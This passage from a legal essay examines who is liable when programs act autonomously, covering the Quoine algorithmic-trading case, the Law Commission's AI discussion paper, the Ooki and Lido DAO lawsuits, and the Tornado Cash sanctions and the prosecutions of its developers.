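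Part of the majority's reasoning could reduce this problem. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program, so a firm could not plead ignorance if it saw from its trading records that the system was profiting from other people's errors and left it running. A programmer might also foresee the general type of mistake without foreseeing the price. But neither argument would work against a firm that reasonably noticed nothing before the first bad trade.

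A learning system also makes it harder to say what the parties accepted. The majority described traders as content to abide by their algorithms as long as the algorithms stayed "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". Boonen's fallback price was one such parameter, but a neural network has no comparable list of values chosen by a programmer.

Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see the result, not on how the program produced it. It works best where there is a market price to compare with. It would be less useful for a hypothetical charity's AI-ranked grants, for example, where no outside figure shows that a fourth-place ranking must be an error.

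Thorley expected the law to develop as disputes arose, particularly over AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own", and he declined to go further than his case required. The majority on appeal thought existing law could be adapted for now, though legislation might be more appropriate later.

England's Law Commission has since taken up the wider problem in a July 2025 discussion paper, which treats causation and the "mental element", meaning the knowledge or intention that a legal rule requires, as separate difficulties. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission warns that even after a claimant has identified someone who might be liable for an autonomous, adaptive system, it may be hard to prove the knowledge that many legal claims require. Quoine had that difficulty with Boonen, even though he could explain every step of his program.

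PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Commission's paper also considers the difficulty of prosecuting crimes that require knowledge or intent, and the "computer did it" argument. Simmons & Simmons discussed that argument in connection with Tyndaris.

Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission also discussed making AI systems legal persons. The Commission warned that legal questions would remain, such as whether to judge an AI's care by the standard of a human professional when the AI is better than one at some tasks and worse at others. Knowledge would raise a similar question, because a court that named the AI as the party to the contract would still have to decide what counted as evidence that it knew of a mistake.

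The Law Commission made no proposals for reform in the paper. In September 2025 it announced ten new law reform projects, which are listed in Whittaker's *Future Law Reform*. They include product liability and automated decision-making in the public sector, but none is specifically about contracts that programs make.

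## Organisations run by token vote: Ooki DAO and Lido DAO

B2C2 knew whom to sue, because one company ran the exchange and reversed the trades. The founders of a DAO can make a claimant's task harder by handing control to everyone who holds its tokens and then saying they no longer run anything. Two American disputes, over Ooki DAO and Lido DAO, tested whether the organisation and its members could avoid liability this way. The courts have mostly held that they could not, though no one had to prove the facts at trial.

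Neither case involved AI. Both DAOs used ordinary smart contracts, and the judges were mainly interested in what people had done around the software.

### The keys to a trading platform

Ooki DAO inherited the bZx Protocol, a platform that the company bZeroX ran from 2019. The Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) takes its account of the platform from the complaint filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for futures and similar contracts.

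The protocol was a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone with a digital wallet could use it to borrow money and bet on the price of one cryptocurrency against another. A trader might put up $1,000, borrow the equivalent of $3,000 and hold $4,000 of ether. If ether rose by 10%, the trader would gain $400 before fees, or 40% of the original stake, and would lose the same amount if it fell by 10%.

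The loans came from a pool funded by other users, who received interest and governance tokens called BZRX in return. bZeroX charged fees and had a website that advertised the platform and helped people use it.

The company also held administrator keys, digital credentials that gave it access to the smart contracts and the money in them. With these keys it could change the code, pause trading or send funds to users. The program carried out trades automatically, but the people with the keys could intervene at any time.

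### Giving control to "the community"

In August 2021 bZeroX transferred control of the protocol to bZx DAO (later Ooki DAO) and then dissolved. The protocol held about $80 million at the time. It kept offering the same trades and collecting the same fees, but the fees now went into the DAO's treasury and the token holders made the decisions.

Kyle Kistner, one of bZeroX's two founders, had explained the reason on a public call. The Southern District of California's ruling in a later private lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), quotes him. He said that many people in the industry were getting legal notices and that he wanted to make bZx "future-proof". When regulators asked the founders to comply, he said, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

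Kistner was trying to precommit, like Schelling's house buyer. The tactic is much less suited to use against a regulator, because a regulator can ask a court for a penalty, while a seller facing a committed buyer can only accept the offer or lose the sale.

Nor was it true that nobody could comply. According to the CFTC, the token holders now controlled the protocol by voting to do the same things that bZeroX had done, including changing the code and pausing trading. The founders had replaced a company's decision with an institutional rule, under which a vote could still stop the machine. (Code with no keys at all, such as some of the Tornado Cash software, raises a different problem.)

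### A judgment against an absent defendant

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, on the same day it settled with bZeroX and the founders. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In December, Judge William Orrick ruled that the CFTC had properly notified the DAO of the case, and he later described the DAO's absence as a strategic decision.

Four outside groups did file arguments. They were the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, both of which Samuels later sued over Lido, and the advocacy groups DeFi Education Fund and LeXpunK. They mainly addressed whether a DAO can break the law at all.

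The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations as well as individuals and companies. An unincorporated association is, roughly, a group of people who join together for a common purpose without forming a company. Orrick found that the CFTC's allegations, if true, made Ooki DAO an unincorporated association under both Californian and federal law. The DAO was therefore a "person" under the Act, and the CFTC could sue it without naming any token holders.

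The only fact the outside groups disputed was whether the DAO could control the protocol. They argued that token holders did not vote on the activities the CFTC objected to, such as letting users open trades. Orrick had already rejected this argument in his December ruling, because the token holders controlled the keys and whoever had the keys governed the protocol. On this reasoning, people control a program if they could step in, even if they don't approve any of its individual transactions.

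In June 2023 Orrick found that Ooki DAO had committed three violations. It had offered leveraged trades to the public outside a registered exchange, acted as a broker without registering, and failed to check its customers' identities or guard against money laundering. He fined it the maximum of $214,514 for each violation, a total of $643,542, and permanently banned it from continuing them.

To justify a permanent ban, the CFTC had to show that the violations were likely to continue. Orrick concluded that they were, because the DAO was still breaking the law and the founders had transferred control to it apparently for the express purpose of avoiding regulation.

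Finally, Orrick ordered the DAO's website taken down. The website made the protocol available to the public, and he thought closing it might be the only way to give the ban any effect. A court that cannot find the people with the keys can still give orders to the companies that host a website. A later proposal to the token holders of Lido DAO, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, noted that the order had led to successful takedowns.

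This was a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not respond. Orrick had to treat the CFTC's properly pleaded allegations as true, and he declined to adopt the "findings of fact" that the CFTC had drafted. No token holder testified about who had the keys or how votes led to their use. The case is therefore fairly good evidence of how a judge will treat a DAO whose members hold such keys, but weak evidence of what Ooki's members could actually do.

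As further support for the allegations, Orrick wrote that the founders had admitted in their settlement to running the platform unlawfully. CoinMarketCap reports that they paid $250,000. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, the settlement order had already treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. The founders were penalised even though they had transferred the protocol, and the token holders' organisation soon owed a larger penalty.

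### The hack and the private lawsuit

By then the DAO's members faced another claim. In November 2021, less than three months after the transfer, a hacker emailed one of the protocol's developers a Word document containing malware. The developer opened it on a personal computer, which let the hacker obtain a private key to all the funds the protocol held on two of its three blockchains. Users lost about $55 million. Funds on the third, Ethereum, were safe because the protocol had finished adding security measures there.

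The DAO voted for a compensation plan. People who had lost BZRX got replacement tokens, and people who had lost other currencies got "debt tokens", which the DAO promised to buy back gradually. According to the complaint, full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence.

The defendants argued that the protocol was "non-custodial", meaning that users controlled their own assets, so nobody else had a duty to protect them. Judge Larry Burns thought this distinction meant nothing if a hacker could take everybody's money by deceiving one developer. He held that the users had adequately alleged a duty of care. Hackers had already attacked the protocol three times in 2020, so another theft was foreseeable, and its creators had told users not to worry about theft.

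The key also shows that a protocol described as run by votes can be controlled in other ways. The token holders' rules required a proposal and a vote before anything changed, but on two blockchains one developer's key could move the money without either. A majority of token holders could be liable for failing to supervise this power, even though no vote had authorised anyone to use it that way.

The users sued the people who had looked after the key, and also claimed that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for all its debts. Burns allowed the claim to continue. Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Hack Victims Can Sue bZx DAO as Partnership, Judge Says* (2023) reports that he found it plausible that anyone who held the BZRX token was a partner. On that view, a person who lent money to the pool and received a few tokens in return may share responsibility for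 a developer's computer security.

Burns did not think this was a radical extension of partnership law. Kitco's *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* (2023) reports that he relied on Californian cases holding that businesses cannot arrange partnerships to gain the benefits of commerce while escaping its liabilities. The CFTC's claim that the founders had transferred control to evade regulators also influenced him.

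Burns dismissed the claims against the other founder, Tom Bean, and two of the founders' companies, but allowed the users to refile them. Kistner and two investment companies, Hashed International and AGE Crypto GP, stayed in the case. Like Orrick, Burns had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so he decided only that the users had a claim that could proceed.

### Lido's defence that it was only software

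Lido is a much larger business. Validators, who help confirm transactions on Ethereum, earn rewards in ether, but each must deposit at least 32 ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. They can lose the deposit if they act dishonestly or make errors. Lido pools ether from many users and passes it to validators. Users receive 90% of the rewards, validators 5% and Lido 5%.

The Northern District of California's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) sets out the following allegations about Lido. Three founders started it in 2020 and created a billion governance tokens, called LDO. They put 36% into the DAO's treasury and kept the rest for themselves and early investors. Token holders vote on matters such as which validators to use. By the time of the complaint, Lido was handling more than $30 billion of ether at once, which would bring in about $50 million a year in fees.

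Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens on an exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued that December, claiming that LDO was a security, a type of investment that issuers have to register with the US securities regulator before selling. He complained about how people had sold and promoted the tokens. He did not claim that the software had malfunctioned or that someone should have overridden it.

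Lido DAO did not respond at first. In June 2024 the court ruled that Samuels had properly notified it through public postings, and the token holders had 14 days to avoid a possible default judgment. They voted online on whether to give a company called Dolphin CL up to 200,000 DAI (a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar per unit) to argue that Lido DAO was not a legal entity. The proposal passed with 51.2 million LDO in favour, about 5% of all LDO tokens.

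Its drafters warned that if the DAO appeared in court, Samuels might use that as evidence that it could be sued. They recommended appearing anyway, because staying silent had not helped Ooki.

Dolphin told the court that Lido was a set of blockchain programs that no person or group owned or operated, and that anyone could copy the code and run another version. It said the token holders' votes were merely "polls", and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity.

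Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in November 2024. He wrote that the actions Samuels described were "the actions of an entity run by people". According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept its share of the rewards in a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Dolphin's point about employees was circular, because it assumed that Lido was not an entity to prove that it was not one. Anyone could copy the code, but that made no difference because Samuels was suing the people who ran this particular version as a business.

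Lido's head of business development encouraged the public to ask exchanges to list LDO and dealt with exchanges that got in touch. The staff announced new listings on social media, and in one post said that LDO was "coming to Coinbase", a large exchange. Chhabria found this enough to support a claim that Lido had solicited buyers, even though Samuels did not say that he had seen any of the posts.

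Chhabria's answer did not rely on administrator keys, which had been central to Orrick's reasoning. Retained keys are strong evidence that people control a program, but a court can find other evidence. Chhabria would probably give much the same answer to a DAO that gave up its keys but kept its treasury, staff and votes.

Chhabria's reasoning would mostly carry over to a DAO that used AI. Suppose Lido's token holders had let an AI model choose the validators and promised never to override it. People would still have created the tokens, hired the staff and advertised the listings. But Chhabria relied on these alleged human acts and did not say what would happen without them. Dolphin's argument would be stronger for a DAO in which an AI also managed the treasury and did the marketing, though a claimant could still point to the people who set it up and profited from it.

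### How people become partners without meaning to

Lido's investors said that, even if Lido was more than software, they had never agreed to be partners in it. This is not a defence under Californian law, because a partnership forms whenever two or more people join to run a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

Suppose two friends buy a van together, sell coffee from it at weekends and plan to split the profit. They have probably formed a partnership, even if they have never used the word or signed anything, because they intended to run the business together. If one of them scalds a customer while serving coffee, the customer can sue them both.

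The law is meant to protect people who deal with a business whose owners have not chosen a legal form for it. Without this rule, the friends could keep the profits from the van and tell the injured customer that no business existed. Chhabria thought that, on the facts alleged, Lido's founders had also joined together to run a staking service for profit.

The defendants pointed out several ways Lido did not look like a partnership. For example, new partners normally need every existing partner's consent, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria replied that the consent requirement is only a default rule, which partners can change by agreement, even an unspoken one. The founders had designed Lido so that people could join by buying tokens, and he could reasonably infer that they had agreed to admit buyers as partners.

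It also did not matter that nobody had alleged an explicit agreement to share profits and losses, because in California sharing profits is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement. Lido had not yet paid token holders any profits, though it planned to, according to the complaint.

Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* makes the fair point, in the defendants' favour, that a DAO does not necessarily imply a legal entity or an intention to share profits. A group that used tokens to vote on which charity should receive its members' donations would not be running a business for profit. It could argue more strongly that it was not a partnership, although a court might still call it an unincorporated association, as Orrick called Ooki.

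### Why three investors stayed in and one got out

Samuels sued four investment firms as partners in Lido. If he won, each firm could have to pay everything Lido owed him and the other buyers he hoped to represent, and could then try to recover some of it from the other partners. The outcome for each firm depended on the conduct he alleged in his complaint.

| Investor | Alleged involvement | Result |
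|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million LDO, guided Lido's development, wrote code and advised on governance | Stayed in |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of LDO, announced that it would take part in governance and once gave its opinion on Lido's focus | Stayed in |
| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of LDO, voted to sell itself more and said it looked forward to being more active in governance | Stayed in, as a "closer call" |
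| Robot Ventures | Joined other buyers in a purchase of 30 million LDO; a founder praised Lido | Dismissed |

Dragonfly and Robot argued that a partner must have "ultimate control" of the business, which none of the investors had. Chhabria disagreed, reasoning that the partners as a group must control the business, but each one needs only a right to take part in managing it.

Chhabria dismissed Robot from the case because the complaint gave no example of the firm participating in the Lido partnership. Samuels's *Amended Complaint* (2024) stated that both of Robot's founders had participated and that Lido had publicly called the firm a strategic partner, but the only specific action by Robot that Chhabria found was buying tokens. He allowed Samuels to bring the firm back into the case if evidence of active participation emerged.

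Samuels's theory of partnership was narrower than the one Burns had accepted. He argued that the only partners were those who held enough LDO tokens to participate meaningfully in running the business. He had good reason to avoid the wider theory, as it would have made him a partner too. Some defendants argued that Samuels shared the blame for any wrongdoing because he had bought LDO. Chhabria rejected this because nothing suggested that Samuels, who held 132 of a billion tokens, had helped to run Lido.

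Chhabria was ruling on the pleadings, so the investors have not yet had to answer evidence. He said evidence might show that the partnership included only the founders, or everyone who had voted or held LDO. A firm that joined the partnership might still avoid liability for things that happened before it joined.

The litigation has since moved slowly. In January 2025 the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to become co-lead counsel for the suing investors, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September the court found the defence had waived any right to private arbitration by litigating for many months first. In October the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California, reached the same conclusion about Andreessen Horowitz in a similar case over another DAO, Compound. These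 rulings keep the disputes in open court but do not settle who the partners in a DAO are.

### The incentive to do nothing

The difference between Dragonfly and Robot gives investors a reason to stay out of governance. Suppose a fund owns 3% of a DAO's tokens and discovers a serious fault in a planned software update. If it campaigns against the update and wins the vote, it will protect the users but also create evidence that it helps to run the business. If it says nothing, it will look more like Robot.

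This incentive is troubling because DAOs normally override their own software by vote. The holders with the most votes and expertise are best able to prevent harm, but they are also the most likely to be partners if they try. In the Ooki case, the power to pause trading helped make the DAO liable. In the Lido case, using influence, or promising to use it, kept an investor in the lawsuit.

Token holders who never vote may still be liable, because under the theory that Burns accepted in the bZx case, a silent holder may also be a partner. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns that owning a token could be enough to create liability if other courts follow him. On that theory, a holder worried about liability has reason to sell the tokens, but one who keeps them gains no protection by not voting. Even Samuels's narrower theory refers to people with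 the capacity to participate, so a firm with 10% of the votes could struggle to argue that never using them kept it from being a partner.

Large holders also have money to lose if the software fails. A fund with $70 million of tokens may decide that preventing a disaster is worth the legal risk. The incentive to keep quiet is probably strongest for holders with moderate stakes, who have some influence but less to lose from a fault, and can hope that someone else will deal with it.

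Miles Jennings of a16z Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, made the broader objection that under the ruling even a forum post could be enough to make someone liable (The Defiant, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). If that were right, the law would discourage the open discussion that is supposed to replace a board of directors.

Jennings's employer was a defendant, and the objection overstates the ruling. Chhabria gave weight to the size of Andreessen Horowitz's purchase, inferring from it that the firm could influence decisions. A person with 132 tokens who posted a comment would have no such influence. But the objection has some basis, because the complaint's main evidence against the firm, apart from the purchase, was an announcement that it would contribute and a single opinion about what Lido should focus on. Given that evidence,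 a cautious lawyer might well advise a large investor to say less.

Others think the industry exaggerates how leaderless these organisations are. DL News reports that some lawyers and regulators believe most DAOs have founders or backers whom a court can hold liable. Lido fits this description if Samuels is right. He alleges that its founders and early institutional investors own most of the tokens and can therefore decide any vote.

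### Registering a legal entity

DAO members who want to vote without risking their own money can also register the organisation as a legal entity with limited liability. If such an entity loses a lawsuit, it pays from its own funds, and its members normally lose no more than they put in. The investors in Lido were at risk because state partnership law makes partners liable for one another's business debts, but Chhabria noted that partners can avoid this through their agreement or by forming a limited partnership or a limited liability partnership. Dechert reports that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have also passed laws that limit liability for DAOs.

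This largely answers the complaint about incentives. In a registered DAO, the fund that discovered a faulty update could campaign against it without becoming a general partner. It would still be liable for any wrong it committed itself, as shareholders and company directors are.

Registration has drawbacks that some DAOs were set up to avoid. A registered entity has a name and an address to which a regulator can send legal papers, so its members can no longer say that nobody is in charge. Kistner wanted to be able to tell regulators that the founders could do nothing, and the founders of a registered company could hardly have said that. Registering with a state also does not satisfy the CFTC's rules for exchanges or the securities regulator's rules for tokens. Ooki would have had to follow the CFTC's rules whatever its legal form.

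The entity also has to run the business. Lido's founders had set up some companies, but these operated a website, and their legal documents said they did not control Lido. When Dolphin cited them as evidence that Lido was not a partnership, Chhabria replied that they were separate from the business Samuels was suing. If one of them had owned and run the staking service, Samuels could still have sued that company for selling unregistered tokens, but reaching the investors' own money would have been much harder.

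## Code that no one can change: Tornado Cash

Ooki DAO's token holders could still pause its programs because they held the keys. In May 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is paying whom on the Ethereum blockchain, permanently gave up the keys to its main programs. Nobody has been able to alter or stop those programs since. An American appeals court later held that the programs therefore could not be sanctioned, but an American jury and a Dutch court have each convicted one of the developers.

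Tornado Cash is ordinary software with no AI in it.

### How the service hides a payment

Payments on Ethereum are public. The blockchain shows the amount and the sender's and recipient's addresses, but not their names. Anyone who learns who owns an address can look up the other payments made from it.

Suppose Ana wants to move 100 ether to a new wallet without anyone connecting it to her old one. She sends the ether to a smart contract called a pool, which takes only 100-ether deposits, and receives a secret password. Days later she uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to the new wallet. An observer can see that Ana's old wallet paid the pool and that the pool paid some new wallet. The observer can't tell which deposit the withdrawal came from if hundreds of other people have made the same deposit, but the connection is obvious if Ana is the only user.

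The pool has to check that Ana is owed money without identifying her deposit. Her software therefore sends it a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

People have honest reasons to use Tornado Cash. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court's opinion on the sanctions, describes a user who donated to the Ukrainian war effort and feared that Russian hackers would target him if they traced the gift. Tornado Cash is also useful to thieves. According to figures the opinion cites, nearly a quarter of the money sent to services of this kind in 2022 had ties to money laundering.

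### Giving up the keys

When Tornado Cash launched in August 2019, its developers controlled users' funds through a shared wallet. They gave up this control in two steps, which later accounts often treat as one.

The first step was a "trusted setup ceremony". The zero-knowledge proofs depend on numbers that people generate from a secret, and anyone who knew the whole secret could forge a proof and withdraw other users' money. In earlier versions, only members of the project had generated these numbers, so users had to trust that they had destroyed the secret. In May 2020 the developers invited the public to take part. Each participant added a piece of the secret and was supposed to destroy it afterwards, so a forger would have needed every participant's piece.

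The ceremony drew 1,114 contributions over ten days. *Tornado Cash*, a page on the blockchain assessment site L2BEAT, lists 664 of them as anonymous. One person could have made many of these, but this matters little because a single honest participant is enough to prevent forgery.

The developers could still change the code after the ceremony. The Block's *Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash completes its trusted set-up ceremony* (2020) reported on 13 May that they still planned to test the system and then make final changes so that nobody could ever modify it. They did so the following Monday with a separate update that removed their keys. The pools now have no administrator and cannot be paused or upgraded, according to L2BEAT, and money can leave only with a valid proof.

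CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) reports that Roman Storm, one of the three founders, thought the developers now had little legal liability because the code ran by itself. Kyle Kistner later said something similar about bZx, but Storm's claim had a much better factual basis, at least for the pools. In the same article, the US Treasury's financial crimes office warned that services like Tornado Cash could count as money transmitters, which have legal duties under the Bank Secrecy Act.

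### What people could still change

Ana's new wallet starts out empty, but she needs ether to pay the network's fee for a withdrawal. If she sends some from her old wallet, she creates the connection she wanted to hide. Tornado Cash's developers therefore supplemented the pools with relayers, outside operators who pay the fee for the user and deduct it, plus a charge of their own, from the withdrawal.

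Operators had to put up a deposit of TORN, the project's governance token, to join the official list of relayers. For most withdrawals through a relayer, another smart contract collected a fee from the relayer and paid it to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens to vote. People could change the contracts that did this.

| Part of the service | What it did | Who could change it after May 2020 |
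|---|---|---|
| Pools | Held deposits and paid them out on proof | Nobody |
| Relayer list and fees | Admitted relayers and charged them for most withdrawals | TORN holders, by vote |
| Official list of pools | Recorded which pools belonged to the project | TORN holders, by vote |
| Website | Gave users an easy way to reach the pools | Whoever ran it |

None of this gave anyone power over money already in a pool. If the founders had learned that a thief was about to deposit stolen ether, they could have taken down the website, but a thief with some technical skill could still have sent the ether directly to the pool. The founders could affect only how easy and how private the service was to use.

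### Why sanctions could not block the pools

In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with the service. The listing covered the website and dozens of smart contracts, including at least 20 that no one could change. OFAC alleged that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

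The pools kept running because the government had no means of switching off the code. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that the sanctions caused an immediate and lasting drop in the volume of transactions and the diversity of users. Yet net deposits in most pools eventually rose above their earlier level.

Six users sued over the sanctions. The main law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the users argued that the immutable pools were nobody's property. A district court in Texas disagreed, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed its decision in November 2024.

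Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning something means having at least some control over it, including the right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force.

The Treasury replied that its regulations defined property to include contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, but someone using an immutable pool deals only with software. He also said that a service needs human effort, and he thought the pools were more like tools people use to perform a service.

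The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett pointed out that the owner of a vending machine can restock it, unplug it or destroy it. The developers of Tornado Cash couldn't do any of these things to the pools, even if they wanted to keep North Korea out.

His argument depends entirely on how completely the code was locked. If the developers had kept one key that could pause withdrawals, they would have been in much the same position as the owner of the vending machine. Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that OFAC may still be able to sanction smart contracts that people can change. The Lazarus Group also stayed on the sanctions list, so the ruling did not make it legal to do business with the hackers.

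The same reasoning would apply only partly to a system that used AI. A large AI model usually runs on computers that somebody owns and can turn off. If such a model decided which payments an immutable contract made, the computers' owner could not change the contract but could stop the model from sending it instructions.

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether that entity had an interest in the pools. It also did not have to decide whether the people who built the service had broken the law. One passage sounds helpful to them, because it describes the developers as having ended any offer to users, and any role in it, by making the code immutable. But Willett was explaining why users had no contract with the developers, and the passage does not cover the website or the relayers.

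Another district court had upheld the sanctions in a separate challenge by the advocacy group Coin Center, and an appeal was pending, according to Levin and colleagues. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025 (Willkie, 2025). Willett admitted that putting uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority had "real-world downsides", but he thought it was up to Congress to change the law.

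### When locked code needs a repair

Nobody can fix the pools either. On 6 December 2026, amid rapid AI-powered advances in cryptography, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, warned about BN256, a piece of cryptography that the pools use to check proofs. Harrison (2026), in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning*, reports that users took out more than $28 million within about a day.

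The 2020 ceremony protected users against a forger who had collected every piece of the secret. It doesn't protect them if someone breaks the underlying mathematics, which might let an attacker forge proofs and empty the pools. The developers of an ordinary service would pause withdrawals and install a replacement. Tornado Cash's token holders could at most set up new pools and encourage people to use them. Users would have to move their own money, and anyone who missed the news or had lost their password couldn't.

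Keeping a key has its own dangers. The hacker who robbed bZx's users needed only one developer's key, and Tornado Cash's pools have no such key to steal. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers accepted the risk of an unfixable flaw to remove the risk of a stolen or misused key. That may well have been reasonable for a short, fixed program that auditors had checked. It would be much harder to defend for a complicated program, or for an AI model whose mistakes are mostly discovered in use.

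### The case against Roman Storm

The lock protected the pools because the sanctions law applied only to things that somebody could own. Criminal liability depends on what a person did, knew and intended, so the lock has protected the founders much less.

In August 2023 American prosecutors charged Storm and another founder, Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They said that Storm and his partners still ran or profited from what surrounded the pools, including the website, the other components and the tokens, so their case did not require Storm to have had any power over the pools themselves in 2022.

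Storm's lawyers tried to have the charges dismissed, saying the government had targeted founders for writing code. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected that description of the case in September 2024, according to Blockworks' *Appeals court rules against OFAC, says Tornado Cash sanctions unlawful*.

After a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm on 6 August 2025 of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises people who develop or operate such services to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence. Because juries do not give reasons, other developers can learn little from the verdict about where the legal line is. Nobody can tell, for example, whether this jury would have convicted a founder who had locked the pools and then walked away.

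Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction and acquit him on all charges. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* describes the April 2026 hearing. Storm's lawyers said there was no evidence that he had intended criminals to use the service. They also pointed out that the Treasury regards cryptocurrency mixers, the general term for such services, as legitimate businesses, and argued that maintaining one is therefore legal.

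Failla asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and then whether merely maintaining it was. He said no to the first and seemed to say yes to the second. He argued that a mixer hides stolen money better when it also contains plenty of honest money, so even an effort to attract law-abiding users could help launderers. Failla told him that he had been "doing better" before he started talking, but she also warned the audience not to read too much into her questions.

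The prosecutor's argument is too broad because it would also apply to banks and messaging services. They too give criminals more cover when they attract more honest customers, but few people would call their routine maintenance a crime. Prosecutors have a stronger case if they can show that Storm knew about particular stolen money and kept doing work that helped to hide it.

The distinction between creating and maintaining still matters to anyone who plans to bind themselves this way. Locked pools need no maintenance, so any maintenance Storm did after May 2020 must have been on something else. If creating the code is legal and only maintaining the service can be a crime, a developer could avoid liability by locking the code and doing nothing more. The public would then be left with software that nobody can stop and nobody is liable for. If creating the code can also be a crime, locking it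 is no defence, but people who publish useful code might have to worry about every later use of it.

Storm's lawyers also referred Failla to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for supplying a service that some customers used to pirate music. The comparison helps Storm if the case is about customers' misuse, but less if prosecutors can prove their allegation that he agreed with others to break the law.

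Storm has pointed to Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm that helped the government build its case. Court documents show that Chainalysis operated as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees. A relayer has much less influence over the service than a founder, but the firm's role still poses a problem for any theory that treats helping the service run as a crime in itself.

The government has been inconsistent about such cases. In 2025 Todd Blanche, then a senior official at the Department of Justice, issued a memo intended to limit prosecutions of developers who build mixers. Prosecutors nevertheless asked to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, with the request for acquittal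 still undecided. Storm also has not been sentenced for his conviction, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the DeFi Education Fund, which supports him.

### Alexey Pertsev's conviction

The third founder, Alexey Pertsev, lived in the Netherlands. In May 2024 a Dutch court found him guilty of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's summary, says he developed and maintained a tool that people used to launder more than $2 billion. The figure in the indictment was $1.2 billion. Both are far below OFAC's $7 billion, which suggests that all estimates of how much of the money was criminal should be treated with caution.

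The court noted that Pertsev kept developing the tool from July 2019 until his arrest in August 2022, more than two years after the founders gave up their keys. That makes it hard to describe him as someone who published a program and left it alone.

Pertsev's state of mind also mattered. According to a translated passage in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*, he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the ether in question came from crime. Under this standard, the court did not need to find that he wanted to help thieves or knew about each deposit.

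Pertsev appealed, and DL News reported in April 2026 that the appeal was still in progress. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, argues that the first court was wrong to hold him responsible for letting criminals use the service. At an event described in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), she said the main question was whether a software developer can be held criminally liable. In a brief submitted in his case, Coin Center (2025) stressed the right to write and publish code.

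The best argument for Pertsev is that he could not have stopped a single deposit after May 2020, however much he knew about it. A prosecutor can answer that the founders chose what to lock. Before giving up their keys, they could have added a filter to refuse deposits from addresses known to hold stolen money, while still locking the rest of the code. They did add an optional feature that let users prove where their money had come from, which helped honest users but did nothing to stop thieves. But someone would have had to keep the filter's list of addresses up to date, and users would have had to trust that person. The case raises the question of tracing, which is whether an earlier choice like this can make someone responsible for what they could no longer prevent.

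The Dutch standard might be easier to apply to AI than the Singapore courts' test in the Quoine case, which depended on what the programmer knew. A person can consciously accept a significant chance of harm without being able to predict its form. Pertsev knew how the pools would treat any deposit and was uncertain only about who would make one. Someone who gave an AI irrevocable control of other people's money would also be uncertain about how the AI would behave, and a court might treat that as a further risk the person had accepted.

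## Politicians who promise to follow an AI: VIC in Wyoming and Diella in Albania

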